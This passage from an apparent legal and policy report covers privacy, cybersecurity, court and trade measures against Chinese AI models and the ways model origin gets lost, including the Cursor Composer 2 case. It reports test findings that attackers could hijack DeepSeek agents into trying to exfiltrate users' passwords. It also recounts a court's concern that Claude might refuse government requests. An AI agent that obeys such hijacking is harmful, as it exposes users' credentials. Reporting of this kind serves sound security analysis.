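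The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing personal data about people in Italy, with immediate effect. It found that DeepSeek's privacy policy was inadequate and available only in English, and that DeepSeek had not appointed an EU representative or cooperated properly. It treated storing data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules and did not cite the chapter on international transfers. The order binds two DeepSeek companies and covers only the "DeepSeek service", so an Italian company can still run the weights.

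Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that Italy's ban was still in force a year later. By then DeepSeek had corrected one of the breaches by appointing an EU representative in May 2025, after the Greek authorities took enforcement action. In January 2026 a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers.

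DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea, suspending new downloads of its app there in February 2025 after the privacy commission started investigating. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that the commission halted the downloads, whereas Christakis calls the suspension voluntary. People who already had the app could keep using it.

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the ByteDance group, without proper consent. It recommended that DeepSeek delete those prompts, appoint a Korean representative and improve its security. Recommendations that a company accepts within 10 days have the force of a correction order, and the company must report its progress within 60 days, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads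 in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a Korean privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April.

Christakis links this cooperation to the commission's record, which includes orders to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The commission had also offered DeepSeek a way back into the market that didn't require it to stop storing data in China.

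Berlin's data protection commissioner tried to enforce the GDPR through the app stores. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

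A store that receives such a notice must review it and reach a decision, but doesn't have to remove the app. Google and Apple refused to remove it, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*. The commissioner planned to use the stores' own complaints procedure next, and possibly an outside settlement body, whose decisions would not bind the stores. The notice carried no penalties like those that made both companies drop TikTok in the United States.

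The notice was also controversial in principle. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that it would make Apple and Google judges of complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become illegal in one EU country but remain acceptable in another. Christakis questions the legal argument. The commissioner relied on the rules for transferring data abroad, but under EU guidance, those rules don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users. Her complaint partly answers this objection because it also described DeepSeek passing data to separate processors in China. The same guidance treats a handover between companies as a transfer, even if both are outside the EU.

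### Can privacy law reach a model that sends no data anywhere?

Suppose a clinic in Milan runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own server to summarise patients' letters. The clinic is processing personal data, so it must still comply with the GDPR. But DeepSeek receives none of that data, so the rules on transferring data abroad don't apply, and the Garante's order doesn't bind the clinic. Privacy law could still affect the clinic's use of the model in two ways.

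One is the duty to keep data secure. CAISI found that attackers can hijack DeepSeek agents more easily than American ones, and Christakis gives some of the rates. Agents running on R1-0528 tried to send out users' passwords in 37 percent of tests, compared with an average of 4 percent for the American models. He also notes that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so the finding applies to a downloaded copy. If the clinic let such an agent handle passwords or patient records, a regulator could reasonably call the clinic's security inadequate. But the clinic could remove the agent's access and still use the model for summaries.

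The other is personal data inside the weights. Developers train language models on text about real people, and the models can sometimes reproduce it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. It also said a company deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. DeepSeek has published too little about its training data for the clinic to check this thoroughly.

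A regulator that found a breach would have trouble correcting it. According to the Berlin commissioner's annual report, removing one person's data from a trained model may require deleting or retraining the model. If the developer has published the model, every copy would have to be deleted or retrained. A regulator could order the clinic to delete its copy, but it couldn't find all the others.

These rules also apply to American models. Meta's Llama contains personal data too, and a clinic that runs it has the same security duties. Privacy law can control how an organisation uses a local model, but it gives regulators little basis for excluding weights because they are Chinese.

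### The Czech warnings

NÚKIB's warnings create legal duties for operators of critical systems, unlike the September 2026 advisory, which American companies were free to ignore. Under the 2014 Cyber Security Act, the agency issues a warning when it learns of a threat, and organisations covered by the act must then include that threat in their risk assessments.

In December 2018, NÚKIB warned about Huawei's and ZTE's hardware and software. The warning didn't ban either company, but the Czech government stopped using their products, according to AccessWDUN (2025). Soon afterwards, the tax authority excluded Huawei from a tender for a new online portal.

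The DeepSeek warning of July 2025 works the same way. It covers DeepSeek's apps, websites and API on devices that connect to critical infrastructure, essential services or important government systems. Operators must rate the threat as "High", meaning likely to very likely. They usually calculate risk by multiplying the threat, the harm an incident would cause and their own vulnerability, each rated on a four-level scale.

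Suppose a hospital wants to connect its records system to DeepSeek's API. If the levels are scored from 1 to 4, and the hospital rates the harm at 4 and its vulnerability at 3, a threat rating of 3 gives a risk of 36 out of 64. Without the warning, the hospital might have rated the threat at 1, for a risk of 12. It can still lower its risk score by removing patients' names before sending any data, but not by deciding that the agency is wrong about DeepSeek.

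Because of the warning, operators must also consider the resulting security requirements when they choose suppliers, and must write those requirements into contracts. NÚKIB says the law doesn't treat this as an unlawful restriction of competition, as long as the requirements are necessary. That protects a hospital from a complaint by a bidder whose product uses DeepSeek's API. An advisory doesn't itself give equivalent protection to an American company that drops a supplier because of it.

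NÚKIB exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if their entire source code is open to analysis and they run locally with no way to contact DeepSeek's servers. The wording resembles Victoria's and is also unclear about what counts as source code. Nor is it clear how the wording applies to models hosted by European companies. A Czech operator that uses R1 through a German cloud company isn't using a service "provided by" DeepSeek, but isn't running the model locally either.

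NÚKIB's technical evidence is more specific and much stronger than its evidence of DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state. For those ties, the agency cites the founder's attendance at a symposium with China's premier and the location of the company's offices in a state-backed technology district. Many successful Chinese companies would fit that description. The technical evidence is that DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and that users may not know when another company's product relies on DeepSeek's API. These findings support restricting the service and are consistent with exempting isolated copies.

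The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from its employees' devices the same week that the country's cyber agency, NÚKIB, warned about them, according to The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency*. In September 2025, NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025) more broadly addressed transfers of system and user data to China. It applies regardless of developer, so it can also cover Moonshot's or Alibaba's Chinese-hosted services, but an isolated copy of their weights doesn't send data to China.

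### High-risk suppliers in EU law

The EU's measures on Chinese technology have mainly concerned telecommunications. In January 2020 its member states agreed on a voluntary "toolbox" of security measures for 5G mobile networks. It advised them to assess each supplier, including the risk of interference by a foreign government, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of their networks. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had restricted such suppliers, although the European Commission said that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than their competitors.

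In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make this approach binding by revising the Cybersecurity Act. Under the proposal, the EU could designate countries that pose serious cyber security concerns, list high-risk suppliers connected to them, and identify the key technology in 18 critical sectors, such as energy, transport and health. It could then ban operators from using those suppliers' components in that technology. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those components after the EU published its list of suppliers. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the proposal before it becomes law.

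The proposal could cover some AI models, although it does not single them out. A model is software, and an electricity company might use one in a control room that the EU identifies as key technology. If the EU had also listed the model's developer, the company might have to remove even a copy on its own servers. That would go further than the Czech warning, which exempts isolated copies.

The same developer's model would probably remain legal in the company's marketing department, because the restriction depends on where an operator uses a component. The EU would also have to decide whether Qwen still counts as Alibaba's component after a European company retrains it.

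### South Korea after the bank breaches

South Korea had a strong reason to reconsider Chinese models in the autumn of 2026. Attackers breached at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By November the reported total was about 100,000 cases.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner called the attacks an "early warning" about Chinese models, but the attacker also used American technology. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker ran the Chinese hacking tool ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

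South Korea's main responses have focused on defence. On 3 November, the National Intelligence Service asked 2,100 public institutions to run emergency security checks (*NIS asks 2,100 public institutions to conduct emergency cybersecurity checks*, The Korea Times, 2026). Two days later, financial regulators said they would phase out a 2013 rule that makes banks separate their internal networks from the outside (Park, *Fighting AI with AI*, 2026). The rule makes it hard for banks to use AI tools against attackers, and regulators had already granted temporary exemptions in June.

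A task force will draft the replacement by the end of March 2027. Experts told Park that easing the rule before new safeguards are ready could create further weaknesses. The change could also give banks more freedom to use AI from any country, at a time when Korean companies are adopting more Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen (김, 2026, *한국 기업 파고드는 중국산 AI…'모델 종속' 경고등*).

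## Which legal challenges could succeed?

American officials have considered stricter measures against DeepSeek than most foreign governments have taken, and anyone who objects can ask a court to block them. Huawei, Kaspersky, TikTok, Xiaomi and Anthropic have all sued over measures like those now aimed at Chinese AI developers. Some won by arguing that officials had exceeded their powers or had too little evidence, but none has won by arguing that Congress was punishing it.

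### Exceeding statutory power

An agency may do only what Congress has authorised. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency.

The government's clearest defeats came in 2020. On 27 September, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked a Commerce Department order hours before it would have removed TikTok from the app stores. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings with ByteDance, not users' videos. Nichols rejected that argument because the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which doesn't let the government regulate informational materials even indirectly.

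Three American TikTok creators brought a separate case in Philadelphia, *Marland v. Trump*. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked further restrictions that would have cut off the hosting TikTok needed to run. She reasoned that short videos are much like the films and photographs that IEEPA lists as examples of exempt material. In December Nichols blocked the same restrictions in TikTok's own case, and added that Commerce had not considered obvious alternatives. President Biden withdrew the orders before any appeals court ruled on these decisions.

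These cases are of limited help to people who use open weights, because the judges protected TikTok for the videos that crossed the border through it. Once an engineer has downloaded a model, nothing more crosses the border, so the same argument works only if the weights file itself counts as informational material.

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in another way on 20 February 2026, when it held six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. That ruling would probably be a problem for an order that charged hosts a fee for offering Chinese models, but not for one that prohibited a model, because the act lists "prohibit" among its powers. Three justices in the majority also wanted clear authorization from Congress before reading such an economically important power into a vague phrase. A host could use that argument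 against a rule that removed most cheap open models from the American market, but it would be much weaker against an order on one developer.

Agencies do better in court when a restriction applies to money they control. In *Huawei v. FCC* (2021), Huawei argued that the FCC, a telecommunications regulator, had no authority to make national security judgments. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FCC could consider security when deciding how carriers may spend its subsidies.

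Even an agency with clear authority can define its target too broadly. In *Hikvision v. FCC* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's refusal to approve Hikvision and Dahua cameras for critical infrastructure. But it rejected the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, which covered anything "connected to" a long list of sectors and so had almost no limit. A vendor could make a similar argument if DHS applied the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" to every product whose programmers used DeepSeek to write code.

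### Weak evidence or reasoning

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must have looked at the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision.

The phone maker Xiaomi successfully challenged a Pentagon listing that rested on weak evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell its shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's heavy investment in 5G and AI and on a state award its founder had received for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". On 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including makers of infant formula and chilli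 sauce. He also interpreted the law as requiring actual control or common ownership, for which the Pentagon had very little evidence. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list in May.

Companies have done worse in court under Section 1260H, the broader law behind the current list. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. That September he rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the drone maker DJI, including its claim that the Communist Party controlled the company. But he upheld the listing because DJI held a state technology award that brought benefits, and because its drones have substantial military uses, regardless of the company's policy on such uses.

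A Chinese AI developer would probably be in DJI's position, because language models have obvious military uses and a large developer may well hold some form of state recognition. Its best hope would be that the Pentagon relied on evidence as thin as it used against Xiaomi. NÚKIB's point that DeepSeek's founder attended a symposium with China's premier looks a lot like the Pentagon's citing of an award to Xiaomi's founder.

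A company on the Entity List can hardly challenge its listing under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from ordinary review under that law. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had listed over alleged forced labour, argued instead that the department had exceeded its powers. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that Esquel would have to show a violation of a clear and mandatory command in the statute, and that it was unlikely to succeed.

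A court can review the DHS order on DeepSeek. Its weak point is that most of its reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, not weights on an isolated server. FASCSA also requires the interagency council to discuss less intrusive measures when it recommends an order. A vendor could point to isolation and testing, and note that Victoria and the Czech Republic exempt some local copies for that reason. DHS could answer that agencies can't reliably check thousands of products, or that isolation wouldn't remove a flaw hidden in the weights. That answer might well be enough, but only if DHS gave it when it made the decision. The court reviews the information the official relied on, according to the act's text on GovInfo. This can include classified material that DeepSeek would never see.

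### Punishment by legislation

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. A plaintiff has to show that the law names or clearly identifies it and also punishes it.

Kaspersky argued that the 2017 statute barring federal agencies from using its products was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular party without trial. The statute named Kaspersky, so the dispute was over whether it imposed punishment. In November 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had acted to protect government computers from a foreseeable risk, not to punish the company. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone except the federal government. By its own account, its federal licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 percent of its American sales.

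Huawei made the same argument against Section 889 and lost in a Texas federal court in February 2020. Judge Amos Mazzant held that Congress was deciding how to spend federal money, and that nobody has a constitutional right to a government contract. TikTok also lost on this argument in the D.C. Circuit in December 2024, even though the law it challenged went well beyond government purchasing.

A bill of attainder claim doesn't apply to the DHS order, because the clause restricts legislatures and DHS is an agency. The claim could be brought against Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act, in which Congress named DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but the Kaspersky ruling makes it very unlikely to succeed.

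A challenge to an agency order alone can fail if a statute imposes the same restriction. Kaspersky also sued separately over the 2017 DHS directive, but the court dismissed that case because the statute would keep agencies from buying the software even if the directive were struck down. If Congress passes a law that removes DeepSeek's models from civilian agencies, a challenge to the DHS order could fail for the same reason.

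### Fair procedure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to use a fair process before it takes someone's property or liberty. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had reviewed the purchase but never showed Ralls its evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The ruling did not give Ralls the right to keep the wind farms or see the classified evidence.

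Ralls had bought property in Oregon. A developer that only publishes weights may have no property or presence in the United States, and courts have generally refused due process rights to foreign organisations in that position. An American host that had signed contracts and bought servers to offer a model would have a case much more like Ralls's.

FASCSA gives the named supplier notice and a chance to object, even if the Constitution does not require them. After an order, the supplier can petition the D.C. Circuit. The act's text on GovInfo bars most other challenges, including bid protests, but allows ordinary contract dispute claims, so a contractor could still seek money it was owed after an agency cancelled its contract.

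The petition is due within 60 days after "a party is notified" of the order. That wording matters because DHS did not file its public notice until 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026).

| How the party learned of the order | Likely last day to petition |
|---|---|
| DHS notified DeepSeek directly on 24 July | 22 September 2026 |
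| DHS gave no direct notice, so the Federal Register filing on 19 October counts | 18 December 2026 |

Published accounts do not report whether DHS wrote to DeepSeek in July. If it did, the October notice almost certainly didn't reset the deadline. A vendor that builds products on DeepSeek's weights has a stronger argument for the December date, because it had no way to know earlier. But the act ties the deadline to the notice that DHS gives a named supplier, so the court might decide that a vendor is not "a party" with a right to petition.

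A court might still excuse a late petition. In *Harrow v. Department of Defense* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a similar 60-day limit for federal employees was not an absolute bar. DHS's silence would be a strong excuse for a vendor, but a weak one for a developer that already had the order.

### Are model weights speech?

Courts first faced a version of this question in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was expression because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. A law professor who wanted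 to post encryption programs online brought another case, *Junger v. Daley*, and in 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

These rulings only partly support a legal challenge over model weights. Bernstein wrote his code as text that others could read. The panel expressly left open the status of object code, the version that only a machine can use. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand or can read like a program.

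The best argument for treating model weights as protected speech is that people learn from them. Researchers study weights, compare them and publish modified versions. Developers also choose the training material and shape how a model answers, which is somewhat like editing. A model that answers questions about history conveys ideas, even if its developer did not choose each sentence. The opposing argument is that most companies download a model to get work done. A restriction on a program that sorts support tickets looks more like a rule about machinery than one about books. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

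A court could accept parts of both arguments. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Courts seem most likely to treat weights the same way. The government would then need an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, and could not restrict much more speech than that reason required.

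Americans also have a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card to the Post Office before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from foreign countries. The Court thought many people would be afraid to ask for the material, even though the law didn't forbid anyone to read it. An American who wants Chinese weights could cite *Lamont* against a rule requiring users to register first, if the court agreed that weights are speech.

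WeChat's users won a case about access in September 2020. Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco found that the app was effectively the only means of communication for many Chinese Americans, and that the government had shown little evidence that banning it would address its security concerns. She mentioned the narrower option of keeping WeChat off government devices. Users of an open model would find it harder to show that they have no substitute.

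TikTok had less success in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the sale-or-ban law affected free speech, but upheld it because Congress had good reason to fear that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million American users. The Court did not rely on the concern that China might secretly influence what people saw, and it stressed that its decision was narrow. The data-collection concern would not support a restriction on weights that users run locally, because these send no data to their developer. If the government instead cited a model's pro-Beijing answers, it would be objecting to ideas, and the courts would apply their strictest test.

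Two late 2023 rulings on state TikTok bans show that a ban's legality depends heavily on whom it restricts. A judge blocked Montana's ban, which applied to everyone in the state. Another upheld Texas's ban on public employees' devices and state networks, although university researchers said it kept them from studying the app. The researchers could still use TikTok on their own phones and connections. A state that keeps DeepSeek's weights off its own computers should be just as safe from a legal challenge.

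### Who can sue

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have suffered a real injury that the measure caused and that a court could remedy.

| Plaintiff | Most useful claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer | Lack of power; weak evidence; a FASCSA petition | It has no free speech rights while it operates abroad, and may have no due process rights |
| American host | Nearly all of them, if an order binds it | It may depend on the same agency for licences or contracts |
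| American user | The right to receive information; the exemption for informational materials | It must show that the government, and not a host, took the model away |

An American host or download site would be the best plaintiff against a broad order. Hugging Face, for example, could claim its own right to publish and show what it would lose. If companies prefer not to sue, users can, as the TikTok creators did.

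FASCSA complicates legal challenges by hosts and vendors. In an April 2026 order in Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit noted that a petitioner must show standing to a "substantial probability" and asked the parties whether the Pentagon had taken a procurement action. A letter from an agency canceling a purchase because the product contains a DeepSeek model would therefore help a vendor's case.

### Anthropic and the limits of procurement powers

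The most important recent test of these powers involved an American developer, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, FASCSA and an older defence statute, Section 3252. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the designation covered all of the company's affiliates, products and services.

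Because only the D.C. Circuit can hear FASCSA claims, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused Section 3252. The Pentagon's behaviour undermined its security argument. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and afterwards his department kept negotiating for a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

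In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion relies largely on FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. Anthropic argued that the definition was meant for hostile actors. Katsas held that it concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Claude had already refused some government users' requests, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would refuse others during a military operation.

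Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that Congress wrote the act to address deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not openly negotiated contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading exposes vendors with ordinary licence terms to action under the act.

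The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion hurt the company, but found no causal link between them. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the judges relied on the timeline. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI limits for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and excluded it only after negotiations failed. The majority also held that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough for fair procedure, because FASCSA allows an agency to delay notice in an urgent case.

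The two rulings differ partly because they apply different laws. Section 3252 refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while FASCSA refers to "any person", so Anthropic had a stronger argument under Section 3252, the older law. The judges also disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary where Congress's words supported the opposite reading. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured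 the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling.

For now, the cases suggest three things about rules on Chinese models.

An agency can refuse to buy a model for almost any security reason. Even Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. DHS used a different part of FASCSA against DeepSeek, but it could probably rely on the same broad reading of supply chain risk, under which it would not need to prove that DeepSeek meant harm. It would also have a strong case under Judge Henderson's narrower reading if it had evidence that China might tamper with the models.

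An agency can't use purchasing rules to control contractors' other business unless Congress has authorized it. Hegseth had announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Judge Lin called this a secondary boycott and held that Hegseth had no power to impose it. The government has since conceded that contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. An official who told contractors to drop Qwen from their commercial products would face the same objection. Part B of Section 889 can restrict contractors' use of Huawei equipment in their commercial work only because Congress enacted it.

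Whether the developer can access a model after delivery also matters. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on a national security system. This was untrue, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the error as a serious flaw in the designation. An agency would be making a similar mistake if it treated downloaded weights as though their developer could still control them. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still support the agency, since FASCSA also covers manipulation of a product's design, which happens before anyone downloads it. But neither reading covers distillation, which doesn't sabotage the product the agency is using.

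### Trade law

China's commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" in response to any substantive harm (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). The discrimination claim is weak under trade law because the World Trade Organization (WTO) excludes government purchasing from its main rules on equal treatment and covers it in a separate agreement that binds only the members that sign it. China applied to join the agreement in 2007 but still has not joined, so the United States does not owe Chinese suppliers equal access to federal contracts.

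A prohibition on private use would be easier to challenge, because the United States has made WTO commitments on computer services. The United States would reply that WTO agreements let a country protect its essential security interests. That exception is broad, but in 2022 WTO panels rejected the American security defence of its steel tariffs and of its labelling rule for Hong Kong goods, because the tensions the United States cited did not amount to a war or a comparable emergency. The United States appealed both rulings to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. The rulings are therefore not binding, and a Chinese win over AI models would probably end the same way.

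Investment treaties offer another route in some countries. In January 2022, Huawei began arbitration against Sweden under the investment treaty between Sweden and China, after Sweden excluded it from 5G networks. The United States has no such treaty with China. A developer that only publishes weights would also struggle to show that it had invested anything in the country restricting them.

### From safest to most exposed

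| Rank | Instrument | Version most likely to lose in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official warning | A private demand that a host drop a model, with a hint of punishment |
| 2 | Procurement rule | A ban on contractors' unrelated commercial use, without a statute behind it |
| 3 | Trade listing or supply-chain order | An ICTS order against downloading public weights |
| 4 | Liability rule by executive order | A right for private customers to claim damages |

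A published warning is the legally safest option for a government because it binds nobody, so a court usually has no decision to overturn. Its legal risks come from what officials say in private.

Procurement rules have the best record among binding measures. They rank behind non-binding measures because an order must survive review, and the California ruling shows that a government can lose even when it could lawfully have stopped buying the product.

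The measures in the third group differ in how well they would withstand a legal challenge. Taken alone, an Entity List designation would be among the hardest to challenge, because courts can barely review it, but it doesn't restrict downloads. An ICTS order could restrict downloads, but challengers would then invoke the informational-materials exemption and demand evidence about the file itself, and American hosts and users would bring a speech claim. An order against DeepSeek's hosted service would be much safer, because the data concerns that persuaded the Supreme Court in TikTok's case apply to it directly.

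Liability ranks last in legal durability only if the president imposes it alone. An order making hosts liable would probably rest on IEEPA, so it would have the same weaknesses as an ICTS order. It would also try to create a right to compensation, which only a legislature can do. If Congress passed a liability law that applied to models from every country, liability would rank second or close to it, because courts rarely strike down ordinary economic legislation. A host challenging the law would have to argue that the Constitution entitles it to offer a defective product without paying for the harm.

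## How easily can the restrictions be evaded?

A restriction can survive in court and still have little effect, because enforcing it requires finding out which products contain the restricted model. Some companies will hide this information, and many others won't know whether the model is in their products.

Suppose two vendors each sell a civilian agency a document-search tool that runs on a retrained DeepSeek model. One vendor knows this, renames the model and signs a declaration that its product contains nothing from DeepSeek. The other signs the same declaration in good faith because it licensed the model from a small AI company that described it as its own work. Either way, the agency ends up using a DeepSeek model. The risk of liability for a false certification might deter the first vendor, but the second needs a supplier that keeps better records.

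### How a model loses its origin

The easiest way to disguise a restricted model is to rename it. Permissive licences such as MIT let anyone republish a model under a different name, as long as copies carry the original copyright notice. A company that offers the model only as an online service hands out no copies, so its customers may never see the notice.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that two files are identical, but it no longer matches once anyone changes the file. Further training changes the numbers in the file, and so does compression, which rounds them so that the model needs less memory. Developers also merge models by combining the weights of several that share a design, and published accounts of the DeepSeek order mention no minimum share that must come from DeepSeek for the order to apply. Distillation trains one model on text produced by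 another, so it copies no weights and leaves even less evidence of the source. It is unclear whether the order's phrase "developed using" covers a distilled model.

Most companies make these changes for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or improving a model's performance on one task. Tom's Hardware notes that companies routinely modify foreign models until it is hard to define where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins.

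Information also gets lost between companies. A hotel may buy a chatbot from a software firm that rents the model from a host, and the host may have downloaded a retrained version from someone it doesn't know. Each contract may name only the next company in the chain. If one of those companies is abroad, an American agency may have no power to demand its records. Tom's Hardware suggests that an American firm could run a restricted model through a foreign subsidiary, but expects the firm to face cloud providers' identity checks.

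Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they run, so the House committees concluded that spending figures can also reveal little about how widely companies use the technology, IANS reports.

Public records get worse as models pass from one developer to the next. On Hugging Face, these records depend largely on uploaders naming the model that theirs came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and used these entries to draw family trees. Models further down the trees had shorter descriptions that relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences tended to change from restrictive commercial terms to more permissive ones, often in breach of the original licence. A buyer who reads only the latest description could be wrong about both the model's terms and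 its origin. The trees also leave out any parent that an uploader never declared, so the records are probably worse than the study shows.

### What Cursor left out

On 19 March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its Cursor coding platform. The launch post called it "frontier-level" and did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. An outside developer discovered this within hours by finding the model's identifier in plain text in traffic from Cursor's software, according to VentureBeat.

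Anysphere then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Anysphere co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss". Moonshot publicly congratulated the company and said, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American host, under an authorised commercial partnership. So a Cursor customer was at least three companies away from the developer of the original model.

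Cursor's research team has since described the work in detail in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team says it chose Kimi K2.5 after testing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted the company's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It then trained the model further on a large body of text that was mostly code. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a short post announcing the report, Rush thanks the team behind Kimi K2.5.

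Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Moonshot base. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot's, roughly nine times the EU's threshold for treating a company that modifies a model as its provider. Measured by computing power, Composer 2 is mostly American, but nearly all of its parameters began as Moonshot's. An order against Moonshot worded like the one against DeepSeek would very likely cover it.

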